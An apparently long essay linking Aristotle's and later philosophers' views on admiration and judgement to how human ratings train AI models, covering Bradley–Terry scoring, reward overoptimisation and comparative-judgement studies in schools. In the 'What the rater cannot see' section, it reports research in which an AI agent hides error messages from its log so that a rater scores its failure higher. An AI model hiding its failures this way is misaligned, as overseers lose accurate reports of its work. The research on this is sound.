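Aristotle's remedy appears in Book III, chapter 4, where he asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. If they wish for what is good, then a man who chooses badly doesn't really wish for the thing he is pursuing. If they wish for what seems good, then nothing is by nature worth wishing for, because different and even opposite things seem good to different people. Aristotle answers that what seems good to a good person really is good. He compares this to health, where wholesome food is wholesome for a body in good condition, and a sick person may find different things bitter or sweet. The good person sees the truth in each kind of case, "being as it were the norm and measure".

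A developer who took this advice would worry less about how many ratings she collected and more about who gave them. But she would first have to recognise a good judge, and if she could do that reliably, she would have less need of the advice. The comparison with health makes this look easier than it is, because a doctor can take the temperature of a patient who finds his soup bitter, but there is no similar test for character. In Book III, chapter 5, Aristotle considers the view that how the goal of life appears to each of us depends on our character. If that is right, a bad judge will also tend to choose bad judges as his advisers and believe he has chosen well.

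Aristotle's own choice of whom to admire adds to the doubt. His great-souled man is ashamed to receive benefits, dislikes hearing about favours he has received, and despises other people (justly, Aristotle says). Many modern readers would dislike him. They may be failing to see his excellence, or Aristotle may have mistaken the manners of a Greek gentleman for excellence. The great-souled man would also be poorly suited to identifying good people by admiration, as exemplarism requires, because he is "not given to admiration", since nothing seems great to him.

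In Book I, chapter 5, Aristotle observes that people who want honour to assure them of their goodness seek it from those with practical wisdom, from those who know them, and for their virtue. Practical wisdom is hard to test for, but the other two conditions are easier. A developer can check whether a rater knows the subject and has read the whole answer, and whether the rater's choice changes when a compliment is removed. These checks would exclude some plainly unsuitable judges, though they would not identify the good person.

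### When ordinary judges do better

When Aristotle discusses who should govern a city, he argues that many individually unremarkable people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner that one person pays for. He says the many judge music and poetry better than a single man does because different people understand different parts, and together they understand the whole.

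Aristotle then raises the objection that it takes a physician to judge whether another physician has treated a patient correctly, and that people who know geometry should choose a geometer. He replies by repeating that a group may know more than its members, and by adding that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

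Aristotle doubts that the argument holds for every group of people, since it would then hold for animals too, and he says the people must not be "utterly degraded". He would let them elect officials and call those officials to account, but not hold high office individually. To apply the argument to ratings, we need to examine why each half of it works.

The feast works because the contributions are combined. Suppose five raters compare two answers about a child's fever, and one of them notices that the friendlier answer gives the adult dose of a medicine. If they discuss it, the other four will probably change their minds, but if each votes alone, the friendlier answer wins four to one even though one rater caught the error. Aristotle was thinking of citizens who meet in an assembly, whereas raters usually work separately and record only a choice.

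In Aristotle's examples of the house and the feast, the judge is reliable because he has used the product. Someone who has lived in a house through a winter knows about its draughts. A rater who compares two pieces of advice without following either is closer to someone judging a house from the street. A programmer who has run the code a chatbot wrote for her is in a much better position to judge it, as is a best man who has given the speech it wrote for him.

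However, Aristotle remarks in the same work that most people are bad judges in their own case. He is discussing the rich and the poor arguing over who deserves power, but the point applies just as well to a user who asks a chatbot whether he or his wife was in the wrong. The user knows more about the quarrel than any hired rater, but he also has the most reason to prefer a particular answer. Aristotle gives no rule for weighing knowledge against impartiality.

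Aristotle also defends the many by arguing that they are harder to corrupt, as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one. Anger may distort one man's judgement, but a great number of people are unlikely to all lose their tempers at once. This argument is good for errors that people make independently but much weaker for flattery, because a chatbot can flatter each of a million users about his own speech, business plan or marriage. Their errors would then all be in the same direction, and adding more users would not help.

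### Recent critics of admiration

Irwin (2015), in *Nil Admirari?* ("To Admire Nothing?"), discusses Homer, Herodotus, Plato, Adam Smith, Aristotle and Cicero, and finds admiration morally significant but in some respects unreliable. Zagzebski separates admiration for natural gifts from admiration for acquired excellences such as virtues. According to Kristjánsson (2017), in *Emotions Targeting Moral Exemplarity*, Irwin's main worry is about applying this distinction. Irwin doubts that people can do so in practice, especially while they are still learning what to admire, even though the distinction is clear in theory.

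His examples are Ajax and Medea. In Greek tragedy, Ajax is a magnificent warrior who sets out to murder his own commanders after they award a prize to someone else, and Medea is a brilliant woman who kills her children to punish their father. Irwin says it is hard not to admire them, even though we would not want them as neighbours. This problem differs from flattery because Ajax really is excellent at something. Similarly, a rater who admires a beautifully argued but dishonest answer is right that it is well argued, but his single preference doesn't record that this was what he admired.

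Adam Smith made Aristotle's complaint about wealth much stronger. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he called our disposition to admire the rich and powerful, and to despise or neglect the poor, the great and most universal cause of corruption in our moral feelings. Aristotle treats misplaced honour as a mistake that some people make about some men, while Smith treats it as a standing bias that might remain even if a community corrected individual errors.

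Zagzebski requires admiration to survive reflection, so she accepts that it can go wrong. In *Admiration and the Admirable*, the paper that accompanied Irwin's, she says we all know many ways people come to admire someone who isn't admirable. She concentrates on the opposite failure, in which we see that someone is admirable and resist becoming like him. She starts from *zelos*, Aristotle's word for emulation. Kristjánsson explains that Aristotle defines it as distress at seeing people like ourselves with honoured things that we could also acquire. We are distressed because we lack them, whereas an envious person wants to stop the other from having them. Zagzebski places *zelos* between admiration and envy, and thinks it can slide towards envy, spite and finally *ressentiment*, a lasting bitterness towards those who are better off. She believes modern people are especially prone to this.

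Her point adds a kind of error that Aristotle's warnings about pleasure don't quite cover. Someone who resents an excellent person has an incentive to find fault with him, so excellence can lower a judge's rating as well as raise it. A programmer might mark down an answer that fixed in one line a problem she had spent the weekend on. A developer who looked only for undeserved praise would miss unfairly low ratings like hers.

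Kaftanski (2024), in *Admiration, Affectivity, and Value*, goes further than Irwin and rejects admiration as a reliable way to detect moral qualities in exemplars. He draws on Spinoza, Smith, Kierkegaard and Nietzsche, whom he reads as largely sceptical of admiration's moral value. He argues that we easily confuse admiration with other emotions and often admire mediocre or corrupt people. He adds that we can pick it up from one another, partly by unconsciously copying the people around us.

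If admiration is contagious, other people's reactions are not much of a check on ours, as Zagzebski needs them to be, because we may have caught our admiration from them. Contagion also weakens Aristotle's comparison of collective judgment to a feast, which assumes that people contribute different things. If a thousand people admire a man because the others do, they contribute only one opinion, and it may have started with someone who was wrong. Even so, Kaftanski's conclusion seems too strong for his evidence. Admiration could often be wrong and still be right most of the time, and four philosophers' observations aren't enough to establish the proportion.

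### What to look for in ratings

Experiments can measure some of these distortions without a definition of goodness. Researchers can make a change that people agree doesn't improve an answer, such as adding a compliment or putting a famous name at the top, and check whether the ratings change. This works less well where people disagree about what is irrelevant. Warmth adds nothing to a proof, but it is part of what makes a condolence good. A rater could also pass every such test and still have poor judgement. Subject to these limits, the table gives an observable sign of each distortion.

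| What distorts the judgement | Where the warning appears | Sign in ratings of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Awe at what we can't follow | *Ethics* I.4 | Non-experts prefer an obscure answer to a plain one with the same content, and experts don't |
| Claims that nobody can check | *Ethics* IV.7 | Claimed expertise raises ratings most on questions without an answer key |
| Pleasure | *Ethics* II.9 and III.4 | Users rate an answer highly at once and lower after acting on it |
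| Flattery | *Ethics* VIII.8 | An added compliment raises the rating of unchanged advice |
| Wealth, power and reputation | *Ethics* IV.3; Smith | The same answer scores higher under a prestigious name |
| Copied manner | *Ethics* IV.3 | A confident tone raises ratings of false answers as much as true ones |
| The judge's own extreme | *Ethics* II.8 | Blunt raters call an answer evasive, and timid raters call the same answer harsh |
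| Resentment | Zagzebski | Users mark down correct answers that show up their own mistakes |
| Contagion | Kaftanski | Ratings move towards other people's scores when raters can see them |

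## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about quality, mathematically

Aristotle's warnings concern what goes on in a judge's mind, which a developer doesn't see. She has a file of recorded choices, which she turns into scores with a formula. Researchers have worked out how much she can learn from such a file, and some of the limits remain even if the file is infinitely long.

### From choices to scores

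The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of 1 point gives about 73 per cent, a lead of 2 points about 88 per cent, and a lead of 3 points about 95 per cent.

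The developer uses the formula in reverse to estimate scores from raters' choices. If 88 of 100 raters pick A over B, the lead that makes this result most probable is the natural logarithm of 88/12, or about 2 points. If 73 of 100 pick B over C, B leads C by about 1 point. Scores of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C fit both results and predict that 95 of 100 raters will pick A over C. If only 80 do, no scores fit all three results exactly, so the developer chooses the scores that make the whole record of choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The developer fits a reward model in the same way, except that the model has to compute each score from the text.

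Choices determine these scores only up to an added constant. Scores of 103, 101 and 100 fit the choices just as well as 3, 1 and 0, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that an answer is good. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can also differ between prompts, and their choices don't show whether a model is better at writing condolences than at giving tax advice.

The size of a gap is also ambiguous. An 88 per cent majority could come from a large gap judged carelessly or a small one judged carefully. The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how often raters go against it, so if all 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is infinite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite.

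*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that if a rater sees everything and chooses by this formula, unlimited comparisons determine the value she places on every outcome, up to an added constant. The constant doesn't change which outcome is best. But the fitted score measures quality only if raters' choices depend on quality apart from random slips, raters see everything that matters, and they share a standard.

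### Values and errors

A best man who prefers the answer that calls his speech hilarious might value praise more than a good speech, or he might want a good speech and be wrong about which answer would give him one. Both explanations predict the same choice, so the choice alone can't distinguish between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what he values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes his biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values, because a planner can ignore the values and produce the behaviour anyway. So even if we knew what someone would do in every possible situation, we couldn't rule out any account of what he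 wants.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, may not lead to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values together. One is that the person values nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that he values exactly what he does at each moment. A third is that he hates everything he does and always picks the option he considers worst. These explanations require little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic one also has to describe his errors in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, can change what people will pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to specify by how much, and why the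 effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Reversing both what the best man wants and his judgment of how to get it also turns a realistic account into one that is about as simple and fits equally well. In the reversed account, he wants a disastrous speech and is reliably mistaken about how to give one.

No developer would believe that, but his choices don't give her a reason to reject it. People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call normative assumptions, which we did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption, in the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters' errors are random and most common when two answers are close in value. This rules out the possibility that the best man wants a disaster. But the model also counts any consistent bias as part of what a rater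 values, so if he always leans towards flattery, flattering answers will get higher fitted scores for quality.

Asking a rater what he really wants helps only a little, because his reply is more behaviour to interpret, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An independent check helps more. An answer key shows which raters chose wrong answers, and a developer can treat those choices as mistakes on the modest assumption that the raters were trying to choose right ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim about simplicity is weaker than their first theorem, because it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language and they argue only informally that a realistic account must be more complex than the absurd ones.

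### What the rater cannot see

A rater with good values and sound reasoning can still reward bad behaviour if she sees only part of it. Lang and colleagues describe an AI agent that is asked to install graphics software while the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log then contains no message, the agent may have failed and hidden the error, or it may have skipped the installation.

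Suppose the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. If she thinks one in ten silent logs hides a failure, she values a silent log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, and prefers it to a visible failure. Hiding the error therefore raises her rating of a failure by 4.4 points, even though it makes the failure 1 point worse. She would prefer the visible failure only if she thought more than five in six silent logs hid a failure.

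Lang and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited comparisons, standard training produces the agent whose work looks best to the rater given her beliefs. When that agent is not actually the best one, it has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, its work looks better to the rater than the best agent's would, and she overestimates it by more than she would overestimate the best agent's. In overjustification, she underestimates its work by less than she would underestimate the best agent's, but the work is worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

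Their example of overjustification involves a program whose log shows nothing when installation succeeds. A rater who suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the job will prefer a long log that reports every step, though she would rather not read it. Suspicion is therefore not a general remedy, because it discourages hidden errors but can also encourage padding. In simulated training, the agent changed its behaviour at the level of suspicion the theory predicted, exactly for hidden errors and with four exceptions for long logs.

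A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can only partly correct for them. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the developer can learn from her choices only an average of the values she places on the two cases. A score that gave a huge reward for turning off error messages could fit her choices perfectly. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations, and standard training failed in all of them. Training that took account of the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

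The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, because she could then judge the agent without a log. Nobody knows an AI system that well, but this suggests that raters would judge better if they knew how often an agent hides errors.

### Raters with different standards

Comparisons show which answer each person prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme of aid for low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes an answer 1 point worse for 80 per cent of customers and 20 points better for the other 20 per cent. On average, it adds 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But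 four in five customers choose the answer without it, so the fitted score is about 1.4 points lower for the answer that includes it.

When a developer pools comparisons from people like these, and every pair of answers comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the others. The resulting ranking may belong to nobody. Suppose 100 raters compare four comments on a student's poem, and they fall into two groups:

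| Comment on the poem | Rank given by 55 raters | Rank given by 45 raters | Average share of wins | Share without the vague comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh critique | 1st | 4th | 55% | 55% |
| Gentle critique | 2nd | 2nd | 67% | 50% |
| Vague encouragement | 3rd | 3rd | 33% | – |
| Lavish praise | 4th | 1st | 45% | 45% |

The gentle critique gets the highest score, although no rater puts it first and a majority prefers the harsh one. It wins because everyone prefers it to vague encouragement. If the developer leaves that weak answer out of the comparisons, the harsh critique comes first. The gentle critique may well be a sensible compromise, but the developer reached it without deciding to. Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 55 pretended to prefer vague encouragement to the gentle critique, they would get the harsh critique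 they wanted.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled score as the preferences of a "mythical" user and ask how well a model trained to please this user serves real ones. They assume that each user assigns answers her own values between 0 and 1, and chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with those values multiplied by a constant *k*. The larger *k* is, the more reliably she chooses the answer she values more. With *k* = 5, she picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time.

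In a rough version of their central example, a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With *k* = 5, the first group picks A about 99 per cent of the time and the second about 38 per cent, so A wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about half, of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. Every pair of answers therefore splits about evenly, even though A is worth 0.20 to the average user and each of the others only 0.08.

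No statistical method can find A in such data if each user supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues turned this into a general limit. In its worst case, every method falls short of the best possible average value by a factor of at least (*k*/2) × (1 + e^−*k*)/(1 − e^−*k*), which is about 2.5 when *k* = 5. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, but Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, matches the limit.

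These are worst cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled scores rank answers correctly by average value if people's disagreements are spread in the same way around every answer's average. Pooled scores misrank answers mainly when an answer matters far more to some people than to others, as with the Pell Grant. Even then, it isn't obvious that a developer should always follow the average, because the average gives great weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to them could be dangerous.

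Knowing something about the users can help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that gives different answers to different groups, which may overlap. It was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees was on average 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning chose, but only 1.08 times as good as what the new method chose. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the earlier limit still applies.

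Raters can also differ because the developer gave them different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half which was more harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The harmful answer scored above the safe one in 4 per cent of cases when the reward model was trained only on the harmlessness choices, 52 per cent when it was trained only on the helpfulness choices, and 25 per cent when it was trained on both. They then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the 25 per cent figure to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

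### The best-rated of a hundred

An example shows how much a rater's bias can lower the quality of the chosen answer. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, and a rater scores each by its quality plus *b* times its polish, meaning its fluency, neat headings and confident tone. Quality and polish each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the correlation between them is ρ. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answer and wants to know how good it will be on average.

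The standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + b² + 2bρ), and their correlation with quality is (1 + bρ)/√(1 + b² + 2bρ). The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

2.51 × (1 + bρ)/√(1 + b² + 2bρ)

The table gives some results, along with how often the same rater would pick the better of two random answers.

| Weight on polish (*b*) | Correlation of polish with quality (ρ) | Better answer picked from a random pair | Expected quality of the best-rated of 100 |
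|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100% | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 60% | 0.79 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 44% | −0.47 |

A rater who weighs polish and quality equally still finds very good answers. With three times as much weight on polish, the developer keeps less than a third of the possible gain, though the winner is still better than an average answer, whose quality is 0. In the last row, she would do better to choose at random. This happens whenever bρ is below −1, which requires that the rater weighs polish more than quality and that polished answers tend to be worse. In answers of a fixed length, for example, reassuring phrases may take the place of useful advice.

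If the developer could measure polish and knew *b*, she could subtract *b* times polish from each score and recover quality exactly. But she would first have to decide that the rater's taste for polish was an error. A rater who rightly values clear presentation makes the same choices as one who is fooled by polish, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

Choosing from more answers magnifies the effect of any existing relation between score and quality. The highest score among 1,000 draws averages 3.24, which raises the 0.79 in the third row to 1.02 and lowers the −0.47 in the last to −0.61. In this example, choosing from more answers either always helps or always hurts, but in experiments with real reward models it first helped and then hurt.

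### Overoptimisation

Measuring this with people would be expensive, because it would take fresh ratings at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

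They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, as in the worked example. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Its square root, *d*, is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 3.2 for 60,000.

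In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, along slightly different curves:

- Best-of-*n*: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves quality at first, and β how strongly the losses build up. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/2β = 2, or about 150 answers, with a gain of 1 point. By 60,000 answers, the gain has shrunk to 0.66, although the proxy's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

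One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score of the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, however. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

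Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood optimisation better. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model, though they warn that other training settings might change this.

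The proxy's random error alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues proved that if the proxy's score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then expected quality always rises with the score, as it does in the worked example when ρ is 0. They think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, optimisation may produce answers so long that extra length makes them worse. In the worked example, this would mean that ρ is positive among ordinary answers and negative among extreme ones.

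The gold score is only a reward model's estimate of what people would choose. The curves therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the ratings it learned from, but not any gap between those ratings and real quality. If the raters behind the gold model overvalued polish, some of the early rise in gold score would come from added polish.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that adjust the language model without a separate reward model. Others reduced the damage by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers cautiously. Gao and colleagues had varied the number of comparisons without finding a clear rule, and Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on that number.

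Their theory treats answers as draws from a normal distribution, like the hundred drafts above. The largest of *n* draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n), and the KL divergence of best-of-*n* is close to ln *n*, so the gain from optimising can grow at most as the square root of the divergence. The comparisons also limit the gain, because a developer can't reliably pick out an exceptional answer without enough data about similar answers. With *M* comparisons and an allowed divergence of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln *M* and *K*. A developer who doubles her data should therefore allow only slightly more optimisation.

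Aouad and colleagues tested this with a much larger gold model, varying the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, √(ln *M*) rises by only 40 per cent. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score achieved, while a straight line in *M* explained 57 per cent. A curve based on ln *M* did almost as well as the square-root curve, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. These comparisons again came from a reward model, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

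## Experiments on people who judge without stated criteria

Education researchers and psychologists tested unexplained judgements long before anyone trained a reward model. They studied people rather than simulated raters, and could often check the judgements against other evidence, such as exam results. The judgements were most trustworthy when assessors compared pieces of schoolwork, and least trustworthy when people rated lectures or chose job applicants.

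### Comparing schoolwork

In comparative judgement, an assessor looks at two pieces of student work and says only which is better. Several assessors do this for many pairs, and a statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, turns their choices into a score for each piece. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they judge one thing alone. For example, most people can tell which of two suitcases is heavier but would struggle to say how much either weighs.

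Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, writes that marking is little more than two centuries old and arose mainly to cope with growing numbers of university graduates. He assumes that earlier examiners judged each piece of work as a whole, and he presents comparative judgement as a highly reliable way to do the same.

In *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement* (2016), Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues applied the method to conceptual understanding, which teachers value but find hard to define. A student can learn to calculate a derivative without understanding what a derivative is. Experts can recognise that understanding in an explanation, but a marking scheme that captures it is difficult to write. The researchers therefore asked students to explain a mathematical idea to someone who had never met it, and had PhD students compare the explanations.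 They then checked the resulting scores against an existing test of the same idea and the students' general results in mathematics or statistics.

| Topic | Students | Judges | Agreement between two halves of the judges | Comparison scores and existing test | Comparison scores and general results | Existing test and general results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-values in statistics | 20 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
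| Derivatives in calculus | 42 | 30 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Letters in algebra (ages 11–12) | 46 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. For p-values, the results of a few hundred quick comparisons matched the students' course results as closely as scores on a purpose-built test did. For algebra, the test did somewhat better.

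The calculus scores from the comparisons barely correlated with scores on the existing calculus test. Bisson and colleagues blame the test, because students who got one of its questions right were hardly more likely to get the others right. They gave the full test to 79 other students and found the same problem. Their explanation is convincing, but it depended on also having the students' grades. Without those, they would have had little basis for choosing between the comparisons and the test.

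In the calculus study, ten of the thirty judges received notes on what makes a good answer. The scores of the two groups without notes correlated at 0.90 with each other, and at 0.85 and 0.80 with the scores of the group that had them. The differences were not statistically significant. Written guidance seems to add little for judges who have spent years learning what a good explanation looks like.

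Bisson and colleagues defend comparative judgement partly by saying that a concept is defined by how its expert practitioners perceive, understand and use it. This is close to Euthyphro's claim that the holy is what all the gods love, and it has the same problem, since it rules out the possibility that all the experts are wrong. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, object to the idea that expert judges make the method "intrinsically valid", and think its supporters treat the underlying psychology superficially.

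Two of the supporters, Jones and Inglis (2023), replied in *The validity of comparative judgement* that they had never relied on that idea. They agree that researchers have to test each use of the method, and they summarise a decade of such tests. In some of these, secondary pupils' scores on a mathematics task rose with their numeracy but not with their skill in written communication, as they should if judges were looking at the mathematics. In a study of primary pupils, the scores rose with both, apparently because the judges gave some credit for good writing.

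### How many comparisons, and why comparisons

A ranking is reliable if a different group of similar judges would produce much the same one. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, combined the results of 49 assessments and found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for a reliability of 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that 10 comparisons per item are generally enough, though they recommend aiming for a reliability of 0.80.

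Comparing each of 200 essays ten times takes 1,000 comparisons, because each comparison involves two essays. A developer who shows each pair of chatbot answers to one rater has far less evidence about any single answer, and relies on the reward model to combine raters' judgments of similar answers.

Some published reliabilities are much higher. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. The software used earlier results to choose later pairings, which tends to inflate the reliability figure because lucky early wins influence those pairings. High reliability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since judges who all favoured neat handwriting would agree with one another very well.

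The absence of criteria alone may not explain why judges do well in these studies. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement* (Jones and Wheadon, 2015), 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 assessed the same 24 answers to a question about fractions, without detailed criteria. Half of them, chosen at random, compared pairs of answers. The others rated each answer from 0 (could not be worse) to 100 (could not be better). Comparing gave acceptable results, but the ratings were unreliable and matched expert opinion poorly. Pupils in both groups could talk to their neighbours while they worked, so their judgements were not fully independent.

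The same researchers re-examined a meta-analysis by Falchikov and Goldfinch of studies in which students marked each other's work. When students gave one overall judgement, their marks correlated with their tutors' at 0.77 on average if they had criteria and 0.72 if they didn't. When they marked each criterion separately and added up the marks, the correlation was only 0.53. But students who marked by separate criteria gave about the same average mark as tutors, whereas students without criteria were harsher in the two studies that measured this. Students using overall judgement may therefore rank work well without being good at deciding what deserves a pass.

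### Judges who don't know the subject

Jones and Alcock (2014), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, had 193 first-year mathematics students compare one another's written answers about an unusual function in calculus. A group of mathematics lecturers and postgraduates compared the same answers, as did nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. The researchers included these novices to test whether the other judges were rewarding tidy layout and fluent sentences. If they were, the novices should have produced much the same ranking.

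Jones and Inglis report that the novices' judgements were unreliable and only modestly correlated with the experts', while the students' ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.77. The students were still taking the calculus module, so a judge evidently doesn't need to be an authority. However, the students had some criteria, because a week earlier their lecturer had suggested questions to consider when preparing their answers, such as whether the explanations were convincing and the diagrams accurate.

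In a later study of the same kind, judges compared short accounts of what a mathematical proof is. Educated people without mathematical training again failed to produce a reliable ranking, according to *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022). Whitehouse and Pollitt add that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging, so general knowledge of geography would not be enough to assess school geography essays.

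In the calculus study, the software sometimes happened to show a student her own answer next to someone else's. This happened 29 times, and the student chose her own answer every time. Although the students knew enough calculus to judge other people's answers well, they were not impartial about their own. Jones and Alcock removed these judgements from their data.

### What examiners reward without meaning to

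Even experts with nothing at stake can respond to things they intend to ignore. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* describes an experiment with ten experienced examiners and a physical education exam taken by 16-year-olds. The researchers prepared two versions of 40 exam papers. They changed ten papers in each of four ways, and no change should have earned extra marks:

- They removed crossings-out and moved stray text to where it belonged.
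- They had hard-to-read papers copied out in clearer handwriting.
- They corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar, which the exam did not assess.
- They replaced some wrong answers with blanks. A wrong answer and a blank both earn zero.

Each examiner saw only one version of a paper, mixed in with others, and ranked the papers in groups of four. Tidying the page and correcting the spelling made little difference. Clearer handwriting raised a paper by the equivalent of nearly 5 marks out of 60, a result just short of statistical significance. Replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a paper by about 5 marks.

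Ten papers for each change is a small number, but an earlier experiment on chemistry papers also found that judges ranked papers with blanks lower. Part of the handwriting effect may be legitimate, since an examiner can't give credit for a word she can't read. The penalty for blanks is harder to defend, because a pupil who writes a wrong answer knows no more than one who leaves a gap. Examiners may feel that the pupil who wrote something at least tried. A rater with the same habit would prefer a chatbot's wrong guess to a reply of "I don't know".

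The examiners talked aloud while they worked. One said that neat writing can make you feel positive towards a paper, and that a marker has to be careful about it. Another mentioned trying to ignore the quality of the handwriting in a survey afterwards. They were aware of the risk, but the handwriting probably influenced them anyway.

Experienced judges may also bring criteria with them. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes pilot exercises in which judges mostly worked through papers question by question and relied on what the mark scheme required, although they were asked to judge each paper as a whole. Some of the success of judgement "without criteria" may therefore come from criteria the judges knew from years of use.

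### Analysing one's reasons

Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991) suggests that asking judges to explain their choices can make those choices worse. The experiment compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who simply tasted and judged.

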